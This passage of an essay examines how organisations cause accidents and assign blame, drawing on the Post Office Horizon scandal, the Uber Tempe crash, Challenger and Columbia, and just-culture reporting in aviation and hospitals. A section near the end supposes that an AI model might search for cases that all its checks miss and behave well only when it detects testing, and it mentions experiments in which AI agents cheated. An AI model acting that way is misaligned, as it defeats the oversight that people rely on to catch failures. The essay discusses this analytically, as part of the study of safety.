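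Malle did find the difference for bad events, and the reverse for good ones. Accident investigators deal almost entirely with bad events, so this exception matters more here than the average. The difference might be better understood as a tendency to protect oneself when things go wrong than as a general failure to notice situations.

Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether the fundamental attribution error is fundamental, or even an error. They cite studies in which it weakens when the situation is easy to see, when people have time to consider other explanations, or when they can imagine doing the job themselves. Busy managers who never expect to work on the line meet none of these conditions.

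Their model doesn't depend on much bias. An impartial statistician who saw only the pressure and output data for the first six months would also conclude that pressure works. The statistician would be missing the maintenance data, so the solution is to record what people have stopped doing. Training managers to be less judgemental would help less.

### Horizon: when convictions vouched for the software

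The British Post Office runs most of its branches through self-employed sub-postmasters. From about 2000 they had to do their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show cash shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters make up the difference. Many who called the helpline later testified that staff had told them nobody else was having the problem.

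At the end of each accounting period, a branch had to declare accounts that balanced in order to keep trading. Many sub-postmasters who could neither explain nor pay a shortfall signed for cash that wasn't there, which is the crime of false accounting. As at the carmaker, people facing a demand they couldn't meet found a workaround, which was then used as evidence of their dishonesty.

The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, but refused to accept any plea in which she blamed the Horizon computer system. Her conviction then became one more successful prosecution that seemed to show Horizon was sound.

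The Post Office used its record of convictions to defend Horizon, its branch accounting system. Paula Vennells, its chief executive, told MPs in 2012 that every prosecution involving Horizon had gone in the Post Office's favour. At the public inquiry in 2024 she accepted that this was untrue, because juries had acquitted some sub-postmasters. The convictions also became a reason not to look for bugs. In an internal report of August 2010, Rod Ismay, a senior manager, advised against an independent review of Horizon, partly because any sign of doubt would halt current prosecutions and raise questions about past ones.

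A conviction is evidence that software worked only if a bug would have made the conviction less likely. In the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions, a bug hardly reduced the chance of conviction, because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Even a hundred more convictions obtained in the same way would have added almost no evidence that Horizon worked. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal reviewed the convictions of 42 sub-postmasters whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013, and quashed 39. According to infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*, the judges concluded that the Post Office had disclosed too little to the defence and that the prosecutions were an affront to the court's conscience.

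The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". One sub-postmaster with a shortfall might well look like a thief, but the Post Office could see shortfalls and complaints from across the country. It would therefore be too generous to treat this as another case of managers misled by their data. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's current chair, says in its *We apologise unreservedly* that many people made harmful choices over two decades.

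The structure explains why innocent people in hundreds of branches looked guilty, and individual fault probably explains much of why this went on so long. The inquiry's 2025 volume covered the human impact and compensation but left open who was to blame. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reports that, by mid-2026, participants had heard that the rest was unlikely before September. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. That would be about 28 years after the first Horizon prosecutions.

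### The moral crumple zone

The sub-postmasters were the people nearest to the machine when it failed, and people in that position often take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and its makers. She defines a moral crumple zone as the misattribution of responsibility to somebody who had only limited control over what the system did.

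A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a hard test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel, and her job was to take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking.

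Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to slow down. It said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to guard against the inattention that sets in when people monitor a machine that nearly always works. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the video that would have shown operators using their phones. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

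The board traced the causes to a company, a state agency and two individuals, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. These outcomes are compatible with the board's findings, since its task is to find causes and prevent repeats, and its rules bar it from assigning blame.

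Elish's term only partly fits this case. Vasquez had no control over the software's design, but she could have braked at any moment, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone while driving. If another operator had been in the car that night, Herzberg might well have lived. But over thousands of hours with one bored person in each car, somebody was likely to look away at the wrong moment eventually. The structure therefore explains why Uber's programme was likely to have a crash better than it explains why this one happened. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention as they drove, and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on.

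## How organisations drift into accidents

Uber had cut back on supervising its test cars before the Tempe crash, and nothing went badly wrong until that crash killed someone. The best-known theories of how organisations come to have accidents are those of the American sociologists Charles Perrow and Diane Vaughan and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. These theories make different predictions, so accident records can help in choosing between them.

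### Perrow: accidents built into the design

Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve's light in the control room went out anyway, because it showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Another gauge made the cooling system look too full, so the operators cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted.

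Perrow blamed what he called "normal accidents" on a combination of two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. Coupling is tight when the links between parts are so direct and fast that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people there usually have time to sort out a problem. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow predicted that such systems will occasionally have a serious accident, however well people run them. He called these accidents normal because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

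Perrow argues that better management can't remove the problem, because operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex but strict drills decided in advance when it is tightly coupled. Extra safety devices can also make matters worse by adding interactions. The relief valve that failed at Three Mile Island was a safety device. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example from computing, in which a badly formatted update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

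### Rasmussen: savings that use up the margin

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes accidents that become possible over years as people make ordinary savings of money and effort, unlike Perrow's accidents, which begin with a surprise. He pictures work as taking place within three limits. Beyond one the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff can't cope with the workload, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency, and staff look for easier ways to do the job. People keep trying small variations and tend to keep those that save money or effort. As a result, practice moves away from bankruptcy and overwork and towards the limit of safety.

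People usually notice when they are short of money or overworked. They find it harder to see how close they are to an accident, because most hazardous systems have several layers of protection. Suppose three members of a ferry's crew each check that the bow doors are shut, and each overlooks open doors one time in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a ferry whose doors are open will sail that way one time in a million. If one of them stops checking to save time, the figure becomes one in 10,000, and probably nobody will notice a difference for years. If another then takes the same shortcut, it becomes one in 100. The second shortcut adds about a hundred times as much risk as the first. As Rasmussen points out, how far one person can safely cut corners depends on which defences other people have already neglected.

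Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. His diagram of the causes includes a shipyard that added heavy equipment, truck companies that routinely overloaded their trucks, and managers who let too many passengers aboard. Other managers put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure. These people worked in different departments and companies, and none of them could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had used.

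If Rasmussen is right, preventing the slip that triggered one accident won't help much, because another ordinary slip will trigger the next. People will tend to use up any extra safety margin, as he thinks they did with radar and anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns will work only while they last. Investigators will nearly always find that somebody broke a rule, since hardly anyone follows rules to the letter, and civil servants can disrupt their office by following every one. Rasmussen would rather show people where the limits of safe operation are and let them practise working near them.

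Simulations in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduce this drift, which shows that the mechanism is at least coherent but not how often it operates. Rasmussen's cases are mostly disasters, and a fair test would also need companies that faced the same pressures and operated well within safe limits.

### Vaughan: warnings that become routine

Rasmussen's shipping managers cut into the safety margin to save money. The people in Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) mostly follow their procedures, but their idea of what counts as dangerous changes. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept as normal what it first treated as a warning under its own rules. Her theory predicts that the record will show engineers examining, explaining and officially accepting each anomaly, while the standard of acceptable damage moves to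 fit the latest evidence.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary ring and a secondary one as backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Commission published a history of how both organisations responded when it did.

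| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at any readiness review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test, so NASA flew on |
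| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas got past primary rings and heated a secondary ring | Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup eroded too | Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, imposed a "launch constraint" in July and then waived it for every flight |
| December 1985 | Thiokol still had no solution | At NASA's request, Thiokol proposed closing the problem. Five days before Challenger flew, NASA's tracking system listed it as closed |

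Mulloy agreed with a commissioner that his criteria for flying had risen as the damage grew. One attempted remedy probably made the problem worse. Before each flight, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joint, which could blow holes in the protective putty and give hot gas a path to the rings. When NASA doubled the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 per cent. After NASA doubled the pressure again, the share was 88 per cent. Witnesses from both organisations said they had known the test could cause damage but wanted to be sure it would detect a bad seal.

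The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard a little. Past success was weak evidence of safety. If the joint had had a 1 in 25 chance of failing on every flight, the shuttle would still have had more than a one in three chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. But a person playing Russian roulette knows the gun is loaded, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) objects that NASA's staff didn't see the risk that way, because each decision seemed correct on its own.

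Most of this fits Vaughan's prediction, but not everyone came to see the damage as normal. In 1979 engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote in a memo that Thiokol's position on the joint was "completely unacceptable". Investigators found no reply to the memo. In October 1985 a Thiokol manager began a report on the seal work with the word "HELP!"

### The night before the launch

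On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, because the rubber rings had to seal the joint within a fraction of a second as the metal around them moved, and cold rubber is slow to spring back. In a Thiokol test, a squeezed ring kept contact with the moving metal at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

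That evening Thiokol held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida, which the Presidential Commission reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, and that the limit might delay the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

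Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, couldn't say how much more dangerous the cold would be. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The managers compared only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the main joints, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. The stronger leak test can't explain all of this, because among the 15 flights in the Commission's table whose main joints were tested at the highest pressure, the four coldest all had damage and 2 of the other 11 did.

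Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. Lund later testified that the company had always had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that night it had tried and failed to prove that the motor wouldn't work.

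### Did managers overrule the people who knew?

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, also describes how company executives and Marshall project managers rejected calls for a delay. By these accounts, named people ignored a clear warning.

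Vaughan replies that the warning looked much less clear at the time. In *System Effects*, she writes that managers and engineers kept launching because each decision made sense to them in its circumstances. The engineers had helped to create those circumstances. Boisjoly himself testified that a test result had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. After years of agreeing that damaged rings were safe, Thiokol suddenly asked for a temperature limit that would have ruled out launches on many winter mornings, and it had little new data.

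But normalisation explains the years before the launch better than it explains the final night. By 1985 NASA's working standard was to stay within what earlier flights and tests had shown to be safe. The Commission estimated that the joint was at 31°F at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight, so even under the relaxed standard NASA had reason to wait. Mulloy relied partly on two tests at 30°F, which used a full-size ring but not an actual joint.

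The case for individual fault is strongest on the failure to tell senior managers about the argument. Early that evening Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Reinartz decided not to. Later that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, and neither mentioned the O-rings. They regarded the matter as settled, since Thiokol had by then recommended launching. But Aldrich testified that the programme's rules required managers to pass critical problems up to him. Lovingood's advice also provides some evidence for Johnston's substitution test, since he held nearly the same position as Reinartz and wanted Aldrich told. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known, though he said this with hindsight.

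### Columbia: the same failure with different people

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The accident is a partial test of whether the Challenger disaster, seventeen years earlier, was mainly the fault of a few managers. If it was, replacing them should have prevented a repeat, and by 2003 NASA had different leaders, and Congress and the White House had changed hands.

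The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that much the same thing had happened again. The shuttle's design didn't allow for foam strikes. Foam had come off one part of the tank on about 10 per cent of the flights with usable images, and NASA had begun to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower rating than similar earlier ones and postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight. Tight budgets and schedules had also returned, and later managers had undone many of the reforms made after Challenger. The board concluded that retirements, resignations and transfers couldn't solve NASA's problems by themselves, but it insisted that individuals were still accountable.

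This is good evidence that the problem didn't depend on a particular group of managers, but it isn't independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. That chapter also gets one parallel wrong, because it describes NASA lowering the official risk rating of the booster joint before Challenger. Documents in the Presidential Commission's report show that NASA raised the rating in December 1982, after accepting that the backup ring might not work. Many managers kept assuming the ring would work, which suggests that even a correct formal warning can change very little.

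The accidents also differed in that the board found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers left about the O-rings. NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts that could obviously destroy a shuttle. The anomalies it normalised had done minor, repairable damage on many flights. Vaughan's theory is more useful with this restriction, because a safety reviewer can look first at anomalies that have repeatedly done such damage.

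### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

From the 1980s, a group of researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of this research, such organisations treat small irregularities as problems to deal with, have people check one another's work, value maintenance, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than mainly to blame someone. If these habits keep the organisations safe, Perrow was too pessimistic about management, and NASA could have stopped its drift.

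The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the weapons had never gone off by accident. But Sagan found a long list of close calls, some of which safety measures had caused. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to take off, and pilots in nuclear-armed fighters were heading for the runway when someone stopped them.

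Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. A high-reliability researcher could answer that someone did stop the planes, and the record alone can't show whether that was due to good organisation or luck.

A more basic weakness of Perrow's theory, raised by critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, is that Perrow placed industries on his chart by his own judgement. He admitted that he had no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, and after an accident almost any system can look complex and tightly coupled. The theory also predicts no accident rate, so a long safe period doesn't count against it. And it fits Challenger poorly, because engineers had been writing memos for nearly a decade about the part that failed.

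The two schools still disagree about whether extra controls make a system safer or just more complicated. Kroll and colleagues side with the engineer Nancy Leveson, who developed control-based hazard analysis. She thinks controls help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. She thinks designing the hazard out is better still.

### Is AI safety testing the wrong thing?

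Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the mistakes behind these disasters. Developers test whether a model gives biased or harmful answers, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and add filters to catch what gets through. These all check components, but an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. One of their examples is a program that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs, although its developers had been worried about bias. The program would have passed a test of how accurately it handled costs.

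They also see familiar pressures inside AI companies, including hurried releases and safety reviewers who can't veto them. They point to the engineers who keep large websites running as a better model. Managers there agree in advance how much downtime a service may have and hold back new features once it reaches that limit. Managers can usually override the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult. Mulloy, by contrast, could waive his own launch constraint for six flights in a row, and the managers above him didn't know it existed.

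Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI", which they think distract from how harm arises in real systems. The obvious reply is that an AI model, unlike a faulty valve, can pursue a goal and may look for ways around whatever blocks it. This undermines the arithmetic of layered defences. The ferry's one-in-a-million figure was correct only if the three crew members made their mistakes independently. A model trying to get past three checks would search for the case that all three miss, and it might behave well whenever it could tell it was being tested.

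Safety engineers have experience with parts of a system that pursue ends, because people are such parts. Staff hide bad news and managers game their targets, and Kroll and colleagues discuss both at length. Vaid's experiments with AI agents partly support each side, because cheating depended on both the model and the organisation around it. A developer who tested only one of these would have missed half of that result. Kroll and colleagues accept that models need to be tested. They argue soundly that safe parts can make an unsafe system, but that is no reason to stop checking whether one part is working against the rest.

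## What punishment does to reporting and safety

An organisation can stop its drift towards an accident only if it hears about small failures, and the people who know most about those failures are often the ones who caused them. The threat of punishment gives them a good reason to keep quiet, but without it they may take less care.

GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide that pilots, air traffic controllers and regulators wrote for the aviation industry, quotes two legal texts that disagree about whether the threat of punishment deters negligence. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 defends punishing negligence on the grounds that the threat gives people an extra motive to think before they act. The legal scholars Robinson and Grall argued in 1983 that a negligent person doesn't notice the risk, so arguably no threat can deter them. Both arguments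 are partly right, because a threat can make a nurse slow down and check a label but can't prevent a slip by a nurse who is already being careful.

Suppose two hospital wards each make 100 drug errors a month. Carelessness causes 20 of them, and the other 80 are slips that trying harder wouldn't prevent. Ward A starts punishing errors. This halves the careless ones, so the total falls to 90, but nurses now report only one error in ten. Ward B punishes nobody, and its nurses report half their errors. On both wards, every ten reports allow the pharmacist to find and remove a cause that produces one error a month.

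| Month | Ward A: errors | Ward A: reports | Ward B: errors | Ward B: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 87 | 9 | 86 | 43 |
| 12 | 81 | 8 | 57 | 28 |

Ward A makes fewer errors for the first three months. Ward B overtakes it in the fourth, and by month 12 Ward B makes about 30 per cent fewer errors than Ward A. But a hospital director who saw only the reports would think Ward B was more than three times as dangerous. Ward B's improvement also depends on somebody using the reports. If the pharmacist filed them unread, Ward A would continue to make fewer errors indefinitely.

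### What happens when people can report safely

The researcher Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units, expecting those with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer. According to Psych Safety's summary of her paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly instead had higher rates of detected errors. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

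Edmondson then brought in a second researcher, who didn't know her results, to interview and observe the staff. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses said that mistakes were normal and that they were never afraid to tell the manager. In a more punitive unit, according to Harvard Magazine, a nurse described being made to feel like a naughty two-year-old after a mistake.

Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Blinding the second researcher makes this conclusion more convincing. But the sample was only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each one actually made, so we don't know whether the well-led units were safer. The study does show that a hospital shouldn't rank its units by their detected errors.

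American aviation tries to reduce the fear by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, has run a confidential reporting system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Under certain conditions, the regulator waives penalties for an unintentional breach if the person reports it within ten days. Some airlines have similar policies. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, by Dekker and Laursen (2007), notes that reporting systems that became confidential all received far more reports. But people choose what to report, so the number of reports can't show how often something happens or whether flying has become safer.

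By 2000, people in Danish aviation were worried that fear of sanctions was keeping air traffic controllers from reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together. A law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, barred the authorities from punishing people on the basis of their own reports, and made it an offence to reveal who had made a report. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), a controller must report within 72 hours to get immunity, which doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

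According to GAIN Working Group E, controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase came from other kinds of event, which controllers had hardly reported before. Even so, if the true number of cases of aircraft coming too close together stayed the same, controllers had not been reporting roughly two-thirds of them.

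The law made reporting both compulsory and safe, so these figures can't show how much of the increase came from the immunity. They also count reports and not harm. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that the reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and that the regulator and service providers acted on them. So somebody was using the reports, as the pharmacist did in the invented wards. But neither document says whether dangerous events then became rarer. (Laws that require AI developers to report incidents will raise the same question about what a rising count means.)

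Many hospitals have adopted a similar policy, called "just culture", which protects people who make or report honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness. *Why Accountability Sharing in Health Care Organizational Cultures Means Patients Are Probably Safer* (Eng and Schweikart, 2020) argues that punishment creates a culture of blame, which deters reporting and so makes patients less safe. Edmondson's study supports the claim that blame deters reporting, but it didn't measure harm to patients, and the Danish figures didn't measure harm to passengers.

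A proper evaluation would use a measure that doesn't depend on staff admitting errors, such as laboratory-confirmed infections, and compare hospitals that adopted the policy with similar ones that didn't. It would also need to check whether the policy had changed how managers behave. Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, observes that many hospitals, including some that paid consultants for just-culture training, have continued to avoid disciplining doctors.

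### Do a few people cause most of the trouble?

Doctors doing the same job have very different records, which they would not have if errors came only from the structure. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) analysed 18,907 complaints that patients had made to official health commissions in Australia. Three per cent of doctors accounted for 49 per cent of the complaints. Doctors with five complaints were six times as likely to receive another as doctors with one, and 79 per cent of those with five received another within two years.

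*Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in the United States. One per cent of doctors accounted for 32 per cent of the 66,426 paid malpractice claims it examined from 2005 to 2014.

Chance alone would produce some of this concentration, because paid claims are so rare that most doctors have none in ten years. If the 66,426 claims had been spread at random across about 880,000 doctors, the 1 per cent with the most claims would have had about 17 per cent of them. The actual share was nearly twice as high.

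A better way to test for luck is to see whether the same doctors get claims again later. Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023) did this in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, using records for 881,876 American doctors. Among those with no paid claims from 2009 to 2013, 3.3 per cent had at least one in the next five years, compared with 12.4 per cent of those with one earlier claim, 22.4 per cent of those with two, and 37 per cent of those with three or more. Luck can't explain these differences, and it doesn't seem that lawyers were just pursuing doctors with a known record, since the pattern was as strong in states that keep past claims private.

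Specialty explains some of the differences between doctors, but not most of the repetition. Studdert and colleagues found that neurosurgeons were four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another claim. But after they and Bismark's team adjusted for specialty, a doctor's past record still strongly predicted their future record. In Illinois, Hyman and colleagues found that an earlier claim multiplied the risk of a later one by 3.1 in high-risk specialties such as surgery, and by 4.2 in other specialties.

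Caseload is harder to rule out, because none of these three studies knew how many patients each doctor treated. Hyman and colleagues reply that each doctor serves as their own control, since workloads probably don't change much from one five-year period to the next. But a steady workload doesn't answer the objection, because a surgeon who is always busy will tend to collect claims in both periods. Still, doctors with three or more earlier claims were 11 times as likely to have another as doctors with none, and few of them can have treated 11 times as many patients, so caseload alone is unlikely to explain the difference. These doctors may also have treated sicker patients, which the researchers couldn't observe.

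Another Australian study, *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, did have data on working hours. Surgeons drew 112 complaints per 1,000 years of practice and general practitioners 75, making the surgeons' rate about 50% higher. Adjusting for hours, age, sex and location reduced the difference to about 20%. Exposure may therefore explain a good part of the difference between specialties, but this result doesn't show how much it explains of the difference between two surgeons.

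Doctors therefore probably differ in ways that matter, but the records don't show how much of the difference is due to skill. Nearly a quarter of the Australian complaints were about communication, and the commissions generally don't rule on whether a complaint is justified, so a rude doctor and a clumsy one can end up with the same record. Even a dangerous doctor may not be at fault, for example if a hospital trained them poorly. The figures support supervising, retraining or removing some doctors more than they support punishing them. Studdert (2017), in *Doctors With Multiple Malpractice Claims, Disciplinary Actions, and Complaints*, warns that there is little evidence about which measures make such doctors safe again.

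Removing doctors with past paid claims would also miss most of the doctors who have one later. In Hyman and colleagues' data, 83 per cent of the doctors with a paid claim in the second period had none in the first.

### Penalties for breaking a clear rule

In 2009 the leading American patient-safety experts Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. Their main example was hand-washing, which prevents infections. Hospitals had run campaigns and put gel dispensers everywhere, yet Wachter wrote in The Health Care Blog's *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009) that staff at most hospitals still cleaned their hands only 30 to 70 per cent of the time. He said his own hospital would suspend him for not signing his paperwork, but he could skip hand-washing for five years without consequences.

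Wachter and Pronovost would allow penalties only under strict conditions, which Wachter lists in his 2012 article:

- The safety problem is important, and strong evidence shows that following the rule reduces harm.
- Staff have learned about the rule and the evidence, and know what they will have to answer for.
- The hospital has made the rule easy to follow and dealt with any unexpected side effects.
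- The hospital has a fair and open system for checking compliance.

Infection Control Today's *Preventing medical errors* describes proposed penalties for repeatedly breaking safety rules. Someone who still didn't wash their hands after warnings and counselling would have to retrain and would be barred from patient care for a week without pay. A surgeon who kept skipping the final check before an operation would be barred from the operating room for two weeks.

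If half the staff don't wash their hands, a typical replacement might not either, so by Johnston's substitution test the cause is structural. When everyone breaks a rule, the psychologist Patrick Hudson's version of just culture, which GAIN Working Group E reproduces, calls for coaching people at all levels for having condoned the violations. Wachter answers this objection by saying that, with a dispenser every two feet, the hospital has already fixed the structure.

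Both views can be right, because penalties are part of the structure. A hospital that suspends doctors over paperwork but not over infection control gives them an incentive to neglect hand-washing. The remedy is to change that incentive for everyone, which doesn't require deciding that half the staff are bad people. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety whom Wachter quotes, called the toleration of bad doctors and nurses "just another systems problem".

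Hand-washing also avoids much of the trade-off between punishment and reporting. A hospital can use an inspector or a camera to check whether a doctor uses the gel, so it doesn't lose much information by penalising the omission. It would lose a lot more by penalising nurses for drug errors that only they know about. A sensible policy could therefore be strict about conduct that others can observe, and lenient about conduct that the hospital can learn about only from the person responsible.

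Wachter and Pronovost had no results for their proposal because neither had found a hospital that enforced meaningful penalties for habitually breaking safety rules. Milder pressure may be enough, though the evidence here is only an anecdote from Davis Liu, a doctor who commented on the blog post. He knew of a hospital where the chief executive personally confronted staff who hadn't washed their hands, and compliance rose from 7 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent. *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (Neerukonda, 2011) contrasts the penalties with the surgeon Atul Gawande's view that hospital staff should work like a racing driver's pit crew, which would make the whole team accountable.

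### Error, risk-taking and recklessness

The most popular version of just culture comes from David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer. As Wachter summarises it, Marx divides unsafe conduct into three kinds. Suppose a hospital requires nurses to scan the barcode on every drug before giving it:

- **Human error** is an unintended slip or mistake. The nurse means to scan the drug but is interrupted and forgets.
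- **At-risk behaviour** is a shortcut that the person doesn't see as risky. The scanner is slow, everyone on the ward skips it for familiar drugs, and the nurse does too.
- **Reckless behaviour** is a conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The nurse knows that two drugs look identical and that confusing them could kill, but skips the scan to leave early.

On this model, only recklessness deserves blame. GAIN Working Group E would not punish negligence either, such as that of a nurse who should have seen a risk but didn't. In his foreword to the guide, James Reason estimates that aviation organisations that have tried to draw such a line judge as culpable only about 10 per cent of the actions contributing to bad events. If so, people could report the great majority of unsafe acts without fear of punishment.

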